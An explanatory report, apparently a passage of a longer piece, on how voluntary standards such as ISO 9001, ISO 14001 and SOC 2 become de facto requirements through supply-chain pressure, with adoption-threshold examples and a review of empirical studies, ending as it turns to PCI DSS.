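# How voluntary AI assurance standards become de facto requirements through supply chains

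## How a voluntary standard becomes a condition of doing business

A voluntary standard is a published set of requirements that no law obliges a firm to meet. Thousands exist, on subjects from the dimensions of shipping pallets to how a company manages its energy use. Many stay optional, but some become compulsory in practice because large buyers stop dealing with suppliers who cannot prove that they meet the standard, and suppliers then demand the same proof from their own suppliers. A voluntary standard is a de facto requirement when a firm that does not meet it loses a large share of the buyers in its market.

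People in the food trade have argued for two decades about whether voluntary standards are mandatory in practice. *Repercusiones de las normas privadas en el comercio agroalimentario*, an article on private standards in farm trade, describes them as voluntary and yet "required for doing business, thus de facto mandatory". In June 2005 St Vincent and the Grenadines complained at the World Trade Organization about the pesticide requirements for bananas in GlobalGAP, a private farming standard set up by European retailers. The European Union replied, according to *Private voluntary standards and the World Trade Organisation (WTO)*, that GlobalGAP's rules were not official EU requirements and did not conflict with EU law, but this reply was little help to growers whose customers wanted the certificate.

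AI standards have multiplied without agreement on which ones count. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and reports that firms are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. If large buyers settle on one or two standards, they will decide what AI companies must prove about their products, possibly before any legislature does.

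### Who writes, who checks and who relies

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is the best-known writer of such documents. It is a non-profit whose main members are national standards organisations, and its technical committees draft the text. ISO does no auditing. Separate companies issue certifications, which are statements by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. ISO says on its website that no firm can be "certified by ISO". Other programmes separate these roles less strictly. Under the vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the owner of a certification programme can be a government, a trade association or the certifying body itself.

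Accreditation is the formal approval of bodies that audit and certify others. National accreditation bodies inspect certification companies and sit in on some of their audits. The accreditation bodies long coordinated through the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), but a new organisation took over its role on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Accreditation is optional, so a buyer may receive a certificate from a company that no accreditation body has examined.

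The firm that wants a certificate hires and pays the certification body, an arrangement called auditee-pays. The buyer who relies on the result usually has no contract with the auditor. Castka and Corbett (2013) write in *Management Systems Standards*, a review of more than 200 empirical studies, that certification bodies also select their own accreditation bodies and that no single organisation is responsible for consistency across the system.

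Certification is one of several ways to back up a claim. ISO/IEC sorts them by who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, a company examines itself or pays a consultant to do the work under its control. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone acting for customers does the checking. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

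In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, an "attestation" is any formal statement that requirements have been met, including a company's own declaration. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's claims about its own controls. SOC 2, the American accountants' report on companies that handle other firms' data, is an attestation in this narrower sense. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the accountants' institute AICPA, insisted in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 "is not a certification", since only a licensed accountant may sign the report and different reports may cover different things. A buyer therefore has to read past the first page of a SOC 2 report to learn what the accountant examined, which is less necessary with a certificate.

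The scope of an audit matters as much as who conducts it. ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, are management system standards, which govern how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and reviews its work. Castka and Corbett explain that a standard meant to suit both steel mills and sandwich shops cannot contain detailed performance levels, so the auditor inspects documents and verifies that employees follow them. Strictly speaking, certification establishes nothing about the output. Other documents, such as ISO 26000 on social responsibility, offer guidance without auditable requirements, and ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) warned companies against certificates for ISO 26000.

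Every certificate or report also has a scope, meaning the systems, sites and activities it covers. A car-parts maker may hold ISO 14001 at one plant but not another. The login-software company Auth0 chose to have its SOC 2 audit cover security and availability, two of the five possible subjects. Either company could truthfully tell a customer that it "has" the standard.

### Four degrees of requirement

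Standards range from those nobody mentions to those that determine who may sell. *Non State Global Standard Setting* (2015), following Vogel, treats voluntary and mandatory as the ends of a continuum, on which a firm may join a programme "voluntarily" because it fears for its market position. Four points on that continuum are useful to distinguish, because people who write about standards tend to claim a more severe one than their evidence supports.

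The mildest form of pressure is a question about the standard in a supplier questionnaire. It is evidence of little more than interest, because the buyer may do nothing with the answer.

Next, buyers score certification, either by giving certified bidders extra points in a tender or by preferring them when offers are otherwise similar. Toyota, for example, gave preference to suppliers with ISO 14001. Published weights in tender documents would show that buyers score certification, and award records in which certified bidders win more often at the same price would show that the weights affect who wins.

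Then contracts demand it. Here the evidence is the clause itself or a formal letter to suppliers, with a date and a penalty.

In the strongest case, a supplier without certification cannot sell. The proof is that uncertified firms lose accounts and have bids refused, and that hardly any of them remain in the market. A contract clause requiring certification is not enough to prove this. Auth0's *How to Build Customer Trust in Your SaaS Through SOC 2* warns that without SOC 2 some companies "won't even talk to you". But Auth0 had just obtained its report and was advertising it, so its account is better evidence of how sellers perceive the market than of how many sales an uncertified competitor loses.

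A large customer can demand certification and still buy from suppliers that lack it. In 1999 Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification by 2003, and an industry association sent a joint letter to remind them. Delmas and Montiel (2007), in *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain*, followed 3,152 direct suppliers in the United States, Canada and Mexico. By June 2003 only 861 of them, about 27%, were certified. Suppliers to the three companies had a somewhat higher rate than suppliers to other carmakers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The limited penalty partly explains the low uptake. An uncertified Ford supplier risked losing its preferred status, which endangered future business, but it could keep supplying in the meantime. The 1999 letter alone would give the false impression that certification was mandatory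 in the American car industry.

### Why a buyer accepts a certificate

A large manufacturer may have thousands of suppliers, and it can't see most of what it would like to know about them from outside. Castka and Corbett write that when carmakers moved in the 1980s from inspecting incoming parts to inspecting the processes behind them, each customer audited each supplier, and suppliers kept separate documents for every customer. Ten customers sharing a hundred suppliers would carry out a thousand audits, when a hundred would be enough. Using one standard and one outside audit per supplier could reduce the work for both sides, and it also moved most of the cost from the buyer to the supplier.

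Cost is only one reason buyers rely on certification. *Vendor Certification and Appraisal*, a theoretical paper on purchasing, compares a buyer who relies on certification with one who inspects what arrives. A supplier facing effective inspection has a reason to sort its goods beforehand, which causes delay, and the buyer must then pay to discourage the sorting. So certification can become more attractive as inspection gets better. This argument depends on goods that a supplier can sort, so it applies poorly to a service such as payroll processing. Customers probably rely on certification for services simply because they cannot see the provider's controls at all.

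The certificate also gives the buyer a defence. If a supplier loses customer data, the purchasing manager can show that the company asked for recognised proof and received it. Auth0, for example, says its security team reviews its hosting providers' SOC 2 reports to satisfy Auth0's own auditors, and its customers can do the same with Auth0's report. This protection is mostly organisational. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, so a buyer who wants one has to write it into the contract. A buyer who mainly wants the defence needs a certificate that other people recognise, and has less reason to care how thorough the audit was.

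In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz distinguish sellers, who use certification to signal quality, from buyers, who use it to inspect. In their model, the market is more transparent when sellers buy the certificate, because buyers can draw conclusions even about a seller who has none. When buyers pay, the certifier benefits from limiting transparency because this sustains demand for inspections. This is an argument for having the auditee pay, which critics usually treat as a defect, but it holds only while buyers can trust that an auditor will fail a paying client.

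### How the demand travels

A certified supplier also buys from other firms and can pass the demand on to them. Some contracts require this through a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers, but often no clause is necessary. According to Auth0, large enterprises want SOC 2 throughout the chain of services they use, so their software suppliers need vendors with SOC 2, and a company that sells only to other software companies ends up needing it too.

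Arimura, Darnall and Katayama (2011), in *Is ISO 14001 a gateway to more advanced voluntary action?*, analysed survey data from 945 Japanese factories. They found that certification made factories 40% more likely to assess their suppliers' environmental performance, although ISO 14001 did not require this, and 50% more likely to demand particular environmental practices from them. Their statistical model allowed for unobserved traits that influence both choices, such as a manager's concern about pollution, which could lead a factory both to seek certification and to press its suppliers. The practices that factories demanded did not necessarily include certification.

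Demands can also stop at a company's direct suppliers. The American carmakers' requirement applied only to firms that sold to them directly, so Delmas and Montiel left the suppliers' suppliers out of their sample.

### When it pays to certify

A supplier deciding whether to comply faces a fairly simple sum. Let *P* be its yearly profit from business customers, *s* the share of that profit that comes from buyers who require the certificate, and *c* the yearly cost of getting and keeping it. If those buyers would all leave an uncertified supplier, the firm certifies when

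*s* × *P* > *c*, or equivalently *s* > *c* / *P*.

The ratio *c* / *P* is the firm's adoption threshold. For example, a hypothetical firm with an adoption cost of $60,000 and a profit of $400,000 has a threshold of 15%. If buyers who account for 10% of its profit require the standard, the firm would pay $60,000 to protect $40,000, so it declines. It breaks even at 15% and adopts the standard above that. The cost should include staff time and changed procedures as well as the auditor's fee. For ISO 14001, Delmas and Montiel cite 1999 estimates for the certification process alone that range from under $50,000 for small firms to over $200,000 for larger ones.

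Suppose this firm, now called firm B, is one of five that buy from one another and also sell to outsiders. Their thresholds differ because the same cost is a larger share of a smaller profit. Suppose also that outside buyers who insist on certification account for 12% of each firm's profit, and that each firm that certifies starts to insist on it too. Each new certification then adds 5 percentage points to the share of profit that comes from insistent buyers, for every firm still deciding.

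| Firm | Threshold | Share held by insisting buyers | Decision | Share for the next firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | certifies | 17% |
| B | 15% | 17% | certifies | 22% |
| C | 20% | 22% | certifies | 27% |
| D | 25% | 27% | certifies | 32% |
| E | 45% | 32% | does not certify | 32% |

On their own, the outside buyers would have persuaded only firm A to certify. Firms B, C and D certify because of the firms that did so before them. The process then stalls at firm E unless the cost falls or another large buyer joins in. If the outside buyers had held 9% instead of 12%, firm A would have declined and no firm would have certified. Two markets with almost the same initial demand can therefore end up with very different levels of certification.

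A weak penalty has a similar effect. If firm B expects only a one-in-four chance of losing a customer that insists on the standard, each dollar of profit from that customer counts for 25 cents, and firm B's threshold rises from 15% to 60%. This plausibly explains what happened with ISO 14001 in the car industry. It fits Delmas and Montiel's finding that suppliers with specialised equipment, which could not easily take their business elsewhere, were more likely to comply. Young suppliers were also more likely to comply, perhaps because they had no long record to offer in place of a certificate.

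A certificate can become less useful to buyers as more of them require it. Bolatto and Pignataro (2023), in *Entering the supplier base through certified management standards*, model a large buyer who cannot tell capable suppliers from weak ones. In their model, the certificate separates the two only if getting it would cost a weak supplier more than the contract is worth. Suppose a badly run rival with the same $400,000 of profit would have to spend $150,000 a year to pass. If buyers who require the certificate account for 32% of the rival's profit, or $128,000, it won't certify, and the certificate identifies the better firm. Once those buyers account for 50%, or $200,000, both firms certify and the buyer can no longer tell them apart.

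That need not be a failure. The rival may have spent its $150,000 on running the business properly, in which case the requirement has done more good than a signal could. Or it may have spent less by writing procedures that nobody follows and hiring an auditor who does not check closely. Obtaining a certificate without changing daily practice in the way the standard intends is called symbolic adoption. As a certificate becomes worth more in sales, more firms will want to obtain it this way.

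### Many buyers or one gatekeeper

In the example, the demand spreads by diffusion, through many buyers who each make their own decision. ISO 9001 is the usual real-world example. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries and found a pattern consistent with European firms certifying first and then asking the same of suppliers abroad. A gatekeeper is a buyer or network that others cannot easily avoid dealing with, so it can set conditions without the intermediate steps, as the card networks did for merchants with the payment security standard PCI DSS. If every firm in the table depended on one such network for 70% of its profit, and the network would really cut off uncertified firms, all five firms, including firm E, would certify as soon as it announced the requirement.

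A buyer can act as a gatekeeper, however large it is, only if it is willing to lose a supplier and its suppliers believe that it is. The three American carmakers were among the largest buyers, and certification among their industry's suppliers in the United States rose as the deadline approached, from 8.5% in 2001 to 20.5% in 2002 and 27.4% by June 2003. But the carmakers did not shut out the suppliers that remained uncertified.

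The two routes also leave different people in charge of the standard. A gatekeeper that finds the audits too lax can tighten its conditions and make everyone follow. Where a standard has spread through thousands of separate purchasing departments, a buyer who wants a stricter audit has to pay for it alone or persuade a committee. Real cases mix the two routes, and the early mix may matter most. Castka and Corbett suggest that a few major firms or governments can have an outsize influence on how a standard spreads, but add that researchers have little formal knowledge of the early stages.

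## 1959 to today: ISO 9001 spreads from military purchasing to world trade

ISO 9001, the standard for how an organisation manages quality, grew out of defence purchasing. In 1959 the US Department of Defense issued MIL-Q-9858, a specification that required contractors to run a documented quality programme, which a government representative could review and reject. Military buyers could not rely on inspecting finished goods alone, because an inspector cannot see many of the faults in an assembled engine. NATO issued similar rules for its members' suppliers in 1968. In 1979 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 5750 for civilian industry, and ISO used it as the starting point for ISO 9000 in 1987. Castka and Corbett also count several US military specifications among ISO 9000's forerunners.

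Under the military rules, the buyer examined the contractor. An air force wanted a thorough examination because it had to fly the aircraft. The civilian standards, BS 5750 and ISO 9000, came to rely instead on outside certification bodies, which the supplier chose and paid.

When ISO 9000 began in 1987, Britain already had about 6,000 BS 5750 certificates, according to *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002). The early push for ISO 9000 came from makers of energy, defence and telecommunications equipment, industries in which the state was a customer, a producer or both.

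Until December 2000, a firm could seek a certificate for any of three documents in the ISO 9000 family: ISO 9001, 9002 or 9003. A revision that month merged them into today's ISO 9001. Most of the research covers the period before the merger and uses "ISO 9000" for all three.

### Governments give the certificate a use

To complete its single market by 1992, as planned, the European Community needed regulators in one country to trust goods from another. In 1989 it wrote ISO 9000 into its "Global Approach to Testing and Certification" and then into a series of product directives. Manufacturers had to show that their products met the legal requirements, and a certified quality system could form part of the proof.

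Accounts differ on how much compulsion this involved. Guler and colleagues write that directives "requiring quality system registration" made the standard an imperative for many firms in Europe and for those hoping to work with them. Neumayer and Perkins (2004), in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, say that the Community let manufacturers meet the requirements by using ISO 9000, which gave them and their suppliers a powerful incentive to do so. On the second account, ISO 9000 was one legal route to market among others, but a firm that made regulated products still had a reason to certify before any customer asked.

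Governments also promoted certification and used it in their own purchasing. BSI, with the British government's support, worked to increase certification in many countries. Public agencies around the world began to require the certificate from contractors, and over a hundred countries adopted ISO 9000 as their national quality assurance standard. Some governments offered firms technical or financial help with certification. In the mid-1990s the US Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration decided to accept ISO certification from their suppliers. The Department of Defense was now willing to accept an outside auditor's assessment of the kind of programme that its own representatives had once reviewed.

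ISO 9001 is therefore an imperfect example of private buyers making a standard compulsory by themselves. Private demand was strong, but it grew in markets where public law and public purchasing had already made the certificate valuable.

### What an ISO 9001 audit examines

A firm that wants the certificate first writes a quality manual, which Guler and colleagues describe as stating the firm's policy and then the purpose, scope and procedure of each activity. In the 1990s the standard covered contract review, design, control of documents and data, purchasing, production, installation, servicing and inspection. An auditor then checks whether staff follow the manual. The certificate typically lasts three years, with regular audits in between. Certification took from nine months to more than two years, and cost the average firm about $187,000 in 1996.

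At a firm that makes brackets for car seats, for example, an auditor might pick one order and ask who checked the customer's drawing before the firm accepted the job, which version of the drawing the press operator used, how the firm chose its steel supplier, and what happened to the brackets that failed inspection. The auditor does not test whether the brackets break under load. If the manual requires a supervisor's signature on every rejected batch and three signatures are missing, the firm has to correct the lapse.

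ISO 9001 covers purchasing, which probably helped it spread. A certified firm has to show the auditor that it controls what it buys, and suppliers' certificates are an easy way to do so. The firm may then ask its suppliers for certificates even if its own customers never told it to.

Castka and Corbett mention two changes to ISO's rules that affect what a buyer can infer from a certificate. A firm can now get one certificate for the whole company, whereas certification once applied to particular product lines. ISO also tightened the requirement that a firm show it keeps improving.

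### The pace of the spread

The number of certificates grew about fifteenfold between 1993 and 1999, and growth then slowed sharply. The table combines counts from several studies. Its 2013 figure comes from ISO's own survey, as cited in *Adoption of ISO9001 through Supply Chain in Vietnam* (Iguchi, Arimura and Michida, 2015). The growth rates are approximate because some counts are round numbers and the studies differ in whether they describe them as certificates, sites or organisations.

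| Year | Worldwide total | Average yearly growth since the row above | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27,000 | | Guler and colleagues |
| 1999 | over 400,000 | about 50% | Guler and colleagues |
| 2001 | over 510,000 | about 13% | Neumayer and Perkins |
| 2003 | over 560,000 | about 5% | *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* |
| 2012 | over 1.1 million | about 8% | Castka and Corbett |
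| 2013 | 1,129,446 | under 3% | Iguchi and colleagues |

Researchers who study how new practices spread expect adoption to follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and levelling off as fewer likely adopters remain. The figures to 2013 fit the later part of that curve. The totals don't show how much of the slowdown came from fewer firms getting certified and how much from more firms giving up their certificates.

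The standard also spread beyond Europe. European firms held 83% of the world's certificates in 1995 and 54% in 2000. By the end of 2001 the United Kingdom still had the most, with more than 66,000, but China had over 57,000. Iran had 618 and Bangladesh had 38. Service businesses, including IT companies, schools and health providers, earned certificates as well as manufacturers.

Adoption in the United States stayed low for such a large economy. Dellana and Kros (2018), in *ISO 9001 and supply chain quality in the USA*, still described the country's adoption rate as weak three decades after the standard appeared. Calling ISO 9001 a de facto requirement is therefore much more accurate for a component maker selling to European manufacturers than for an American firm selling to local customers.

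### Testing the supply-chain explanation

The usual explanation for the spread of ISO 9001 beyond Europe has two steps. European firms passed the demand for it on to their suppliers abroad, and then other firms in those countries adopted it too, even if they exported nothing to Europe. For years the evidence for this account was mostly anecdotal.

In *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006), Charles Corbett tested the claim that "supply chains contributed to the global diffusion of ISO 9000." He identified four requirements that all had to hold for the claim to stand, derived hypotheses from each, and checked them against firm-level data from his nine-country survey. The results were consistent with the standard spreading partly upstream, from buyers to their suppliers. Corbett concluded that a firm exporting to a country may also be importing that country's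 management practices.

Splitting the claim makes it easier to refute. If certificates in South Korea rise a few years after certificates in Germany, Korean firms may be responding to German customers, but they may also be following a management fashion or advice from the same consultants. The supply-chain account also predicts who adopts first within a country. For example, exporters should get certified before nearby firms that sell only at home, and those firms should follow later. Researchers can test such predictions with data on individual firms, but not with national totals.

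The qualification "part of" matters because Corbett's results do not show how large the part was. A 2008 book chapter, also called *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, presents the same study and concludes without that qualification that ISO 9000 "did diffuse upstream through global supply chains". The article's wording is safer, because a survey can show that the pattern of adoption fits the account, but not what the exporters would have done if no customer had asked for certification. A firm organised enough to win orders in Germany may be the sort that would have certified anyway.

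Managers' explanations are consistent with Corbett's results. Iguchi and colleagues cite interviews in which managers at European and American firms frequently gave customer pressure as a reason to certify. Neumayer and Perkins cite many surveys in which market access and customer requirements were leading motives. These answers are useful evidence that customers demanded certification, but weaker evidence of how many firms would have lost business by refusing.

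#### What the country studies add

Two studies used national counts of certificates to investigate why ISO 9001 spread. Guler and colleagues followed 85 countries from 1993 to 1998 and distinguished three kinds of pressure: coercion by a powerful customer or government, the influence of shared professional knowledge, and imitation. Their results supported the prediction that states and foreign multinationals were the main sources of coercion. Certification also spread between countries that traded heavily with each other, and between countries with similar trading positions. The researchers attribute the latter to learning and rivalry, because a firm that sees foreign competitors getting certified may do the same to avoid losing orders to them.

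Neumayer and Perkins covered 130 countries from 1995 to 2001. Their dependent variable was the number of certificates in relation to population, and they estimated the equation

ln *y*<sub>it</sub> = *α* + *β*₁ ln *y*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + *β*₂ *x*<sub>it</sub> + *γ*<sub>t</sub>*T*<sub>t</sub> + *v*<sub>it</sub>.

Here *y*<sub>it</sub> is the certification measure for country *i* in year *t*, and *x*<sub>it</sub> stands for the country's characteristics, such as its exports. The terms *T*<sub>t</sub> absorb changes that affected every country in a given year, such as growing awareness of the standard, and *v*<sub>it</sub> is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The equation also includes last year's figure, *y*<sub>i,t−1</sub>, because firms copy other firms around them, so a country with many certificates tends to gain more whatever else is happening. With this term included, the equation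 can show whether exports or foreign investment helped to explain certification beyond that tendency.

Countries had more certificates if they exported more to the EU and Japan relative to the size of their economy, or if they had a larger stock of foreign investment. (The abstract of the published version of *Uneven geographies of organizational practice* mentions exports to the EU but not to Japan.) More telephone lines and a longer period under European colonial rule also went with more certificates. Among domestic conditions, so did a larger manufacturing sector, higher secondary school enrolment and a lighter regulatory burden on business.

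Low productivity did too, which the authors had predicted because inefficient firms have more cheap improvements left to make. This result could mean that some firms wanted the standard to improve their operations. It could also reflect pressure from rich foreign buyers, since poorer manufacturing countries contain many of their suppliers and the export variable may not capture all of that pressure.

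The two studies seem to disagree about the role of the state. Guler and colleagues found more certificates in countries where government consumption was higher. Neumayer and Perkins rejected their own hypothesis that government involvement in the economy promotes certification, but they measured involvement with a five-point index from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, that combines government consumption with state ownership of businesses and property. Neither measure shows whether governments asked for ISO 9000 in public tenders, and a state may or may not require the standard from its contractors, however much of the economy it owns. The null result is therefore poor evidence against the influence of public purchasing, and it has no bearing on the influence of the European directives.

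Foreign investment is also hard to interpret. Neumayer and Perkins list several ways a multinational could raise a country's certificate count. It can certify its own subsidiaries, require certificates from local suppliers, or serve as a model that local firms copy without being asked. Only the second is the supply-chain mechanism, and a national total doesn't separate it from the others.

Certificates may also increase trade. Clougherty and Grajek (2006), in *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, tested for this effect using trade and investment between pairs of countries from 1995 to 2002, almost the same years that Neumayer and Perkins studied. They found that the spread of ISO 9000 in developing countries raised those countries' exports and attracted foreign investment, but had no effect in developed countries. If they are right, the link Neumayer and Perkins found between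 exports and certificates may partly reflect certified firms winning foreign customers. Controlling for the previous year's certification figure accounts for momentum in certification itself, but does not fully settle whether exports or certificates came first. Both effects can operate at once. For example, a supplier might get a certificate because a German customer insists, and the certificate might then help it win a Dutch customer.

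Other work supports trade as a channel without resolving that question. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* compared several kinds of ties between countries to see which best explained the standard's spread from one to another. Iguchi and colleagues summarise its result as a strong effect of bilateral trade. Grajek (2004), in *Diffusion of ISO 9000 Standards*, found signs that certified firms tended to trade more with other certified firms than with uncertified ones. This pattern could arise because buyers insist on the certificate or because well-run firms prefer to deal with each other.

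#### Firms in Vietnam and the United States

Later surveys show that the pressure on firms to adopt ISO 9001 can work in different ways. Iguchi and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 11,978 firms in Vietnam between December 2011 and January 2012. Of the 1,055 that replied, about a quarter held ISO 9001. The study focused on European rules on hazardous chemicals in products, which exporters can meet only if their suppliers control what goes into each part. Among 270 of the firms, those whose customers made requests about chemicals were more likely to have adopted ISO 9001, as were those with foreign investment.

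These customers had asked about chemicals, which a quality certificate addresses only indirectly, as evidence that the supplier keeps records and can trace what it used. Even so, the certificate seems to have served as general reassurance. When the firms explained why they had to meet chemical rules or private requirements, 41% said it was to avoid having their goods rejected by customs or buyers. The response rate was only 8.8%, however, and firms that take foreign customers' demands seriously may have been more willing to respond.

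The American evidence is less favourable to the supply-chain account. Dellana and Kros emailed 2,924 people and analysed 565 replies from supply chain professionals. Companies with ISO 9001 appeared to have adopted it more as part of a wider quality programme than because of direct market pressure. But certified companies were more likely than others to use suppliers that were certified or capable of certification.

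Guler and colleagues cite an earlier and larger comparison of 514 certified and 1,965 uncertified firms in the United States and Canada, which found mixed motives. Firms were more likely to be certified if they faced regulation or customer requirements, or if they already used total quality management, a popular approach to improving quality throughout a company. Perhaps the American market was large enough for many firms to ignore European customers, so a larger share of those that certified did so out of enthusiasm. It is also possible that by the 2010s certified suppliers had met the demand for so long that they no longer felt it as pressure.

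Together, the studies make it very likely that supply chains played some part in the spread of ISO 9001. Corbett's firm-level tests, the trade links in two sets of countries and the reasons managers give all support this. The studies do not show that private buyers drove most of the spread, and none of them cleanly separates the buyers' contribution from that of European law and government contracts.

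### What the certificate was worth once customers demanded it

Critics have long suspected that many firms adopt the standard only symbolically. Castka and Corbett report the charge that firms adopt it "in a ceremonial fashion" and that auditors are biased and chase profit. Clougherty and Grajek cite interviews with German quality managers, which found that certification changed quality and efficiency very little. They also cite Delmas, who reported that firms sought ISO 9000 whether or not they expected quality to improve.

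Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China for *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006) to learn what determined whether a firm used the standard in its daily work or adopted it only symbolically. The quality of implementation depended on whether customers cared about the standard, how closely they monitored the supplier, and what penalties the supplier expected from them. Because every firm in the survey was certified, a buyer could not use the certificate to distinguish between the two kinds of supplier.

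This result weakens the cost argument for sharing one outside audit. If suppliers implement the standard properly only when customers monitor them, buyers save less than it appears. A buyer that monitors a supplier may also make the supplier's certificate more reliable for buyers that don't, because a factory rarely runs separate quality systems for different customers. That benefit shrinks as more buyers rely on the certificate alone.

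#### Sales, jobs and survival in California

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010). Larger and better-run firms are more likely to certify, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms would mislead. Levine and Toffel therefore used matching. They estimated each firm's likelihood of adopting the standard from its observed characteristics, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had similar estimated likelihoods. Adoption was rare, occurring in only about 0.6% of the yearly observations used for these estimates.

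*Quality Management and Job Quality* analyzes a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. After certification, companies that adopted ISO 9001 went out of business far less often than the control group. Among the survivors, adopters grew faster in sales, employment and payroll. Injury rates declined slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not.

These findings rule out the simplest version of the criticism, that the certificate is a cost with no return. They also ease the fear that a standard built on written procedures could lead firms to cut jobs or pay. But they are weaker evidence on whether the firms made better products, because a certificate that customers demand should raise sales even if nothing changes inside the firm.

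Suppose two matched firms each sell $10 million a year and compete for the same customers. One gets certified, and a large buyer then introduces a certification rule and moves a $1 million order to it from the uncertified firm. The certified firm now sells $11 million and the other $9 million, a difference of 22%, although total sales have not changed and neither firm makes a better product. An uncertified firm that loses enough orders this way may close, which would show up in the data as a higher survival rate for certified firms. Matching on past characteristics cannot remove this effect, because it happens after the match. It also cannot remove differences that the data do not record, such as an owner's plan to expand, which might lead the firm both to certify and to hire more people.

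Injuries are more informative on this point, because few customers choose a supplier for its injury rate. If certification made work more orderly, accidents might fall as a result. Levine and Toffel did find a decline, but it is too small to be strong evidence of this effect.

#### Improvement or signal

In a 2006 study, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King examined whether certified plants grow because certification makes them more efficient or because it signals quality to buyers. A signalling effect should be greater where buyers can't easily observe quality, while an efficiency effect should not depend on what buyers can observe. As Clougherty and Grajek summarise the study, certification increased a facility's growth when buyers faced multiple suppliers and the suppliers' attributes were intangible, which favours the signalling explanation.

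As a signal, a certificate can help buyers by directing orders to suppliers who were already good, even if the audit improved none of them. In Bolatto and Pignataro's model, though, the signal becomes less informative once weaker suppliers also find the certificate worth having. The Chinese survey suggests what can happen then, since suppliers with the same certificate had done very different amounts of work.

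Studies that looked at quality and operations directly have reached conflicting results. Guler and colleagues cite research in which certification improved information gathering, supplier relations and overall quality. They also cite studies in which buyers did not perceive certified firms' products as better, customers were no more satisfied, and operations and foreign sales did not improve. One possible explanation, from a 2003 study by Terziovski and colleagues that Clougherty and Grajek discuss, is that firms at an early stage of quality work may benefit from certification, while firms that already have good systems may lose from the added cost, delay and paperwork. A study would then be more likely to find gains if its sample included many firms new to quality work.

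After reviewing this literature, Castka and Corbett give "a heavily qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether the standards improve performance, and consider the evidence stronger for ISO 9000 than for its environmental counterpart. They also explain that the research is hard to interpret because researchers can easily find out which firms hold a certificate, but not how seriously each firm took it. A study that compares certified with uncertified firms therefore averages diligent firms with those that got certified only for show, so the average effect can be positive even if many of the certificates mean almost nothing.

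The claim that required certificates are hollow is overstated, but the studies that found real gains do not fully refute it. Levine and Toffel studied adopters in a country where certification was uncommon, so many had probably chosen it freely. The evidence is less favorable for suppliers who certify to avoid losing an order. A better test would compare defect rates before and after certification, separately for firms that volunteered and firms whose customers forced them. Until someone makes that comparison, it is reasonable to conclude that compulsory ISO 9001 certification improves some suppliers and helps buyers somewhat in choosing among the rest, but that much of its value depends on customers continuing to check.

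#### Gains for some countries, a barrier for others

The certificate affected who could trade with whom. It gives a foreign buyer a signal of quality and a common vocabulary, so a purchasing manager in Rotterdam who knows ISO 9000 can make sense of documents from a factory in Penang. Clougherty and Grajek (2012) returned to the subject in *International Standards and International Trade*, using methods designed to separate cause from effect, and found that both the signal and the common vocabulary increased trade between countries.

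*International Standards and International Trade* found that countries with many ISO 9000 certificates, especially European ones, benefited most, while for countries with few, the cost of compliance made the standard a trade barrier. A 2006 study by the same authors had found that developing countries benefited and developed countries saw no effect. The later study deserves more weight because it did more to address reverse causation. The findings are partly compatible, since a developing country whose firms obtain certificates may export more, while one whose firms cannot afford them falls behind. But the large European gains in the later study still conflict with the earlier finding of no effect in developed countries.

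For exporters in a country like Bangladesh, which had 38 certificates in 2001, certification required planning, monitoring and documentation as well as an auditor's fee. Neumayer and Perkins argue that firms with poorly educated workforces find this work especially difficult and costly, and their results on school enrolment are consistent with that argument. The standard could therefore keep out suppliers whose goods were sound, even though nobody had designed it as a trade restriction.

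### Industries write stricter versions

ISO 9000 was written to suit every kind of organisation, which made it too general for some large buyers. Soon after it appeared, industries began to publish their own quality standards. Castka and Corbett list QS 9000 and later TS 16949 for cars, and TL 9000 for telecommunications. Each covered a narrower field, so it could be more prescriptive about what a supplier had to do.

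This eased the main weakness of the general standard but gave up some of its convenience. A supplier to both carmakers and telephone companies might again have to satisfy several sets of requirements, which was the problem ISO 9000 was meant to solve. The car industry could ask for its own requirements because a few manufacturers bought most of what its suppliers made.

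## 1999 to today: card networks impose PCI DSS by contract

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for every business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks put it into their contracts with banks, and the banks put it into their contracts with shops, hotels and websites. It therefore did not have to spread from one purchasing department to the next, as ISO 9001 did. The lawyers Wilson and Roman, in *PCI DSS and card brands*, call the arrangement a "private regulatory system" and say companies must take part in it to function in the modern economy.

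### Rival programmes become one standard

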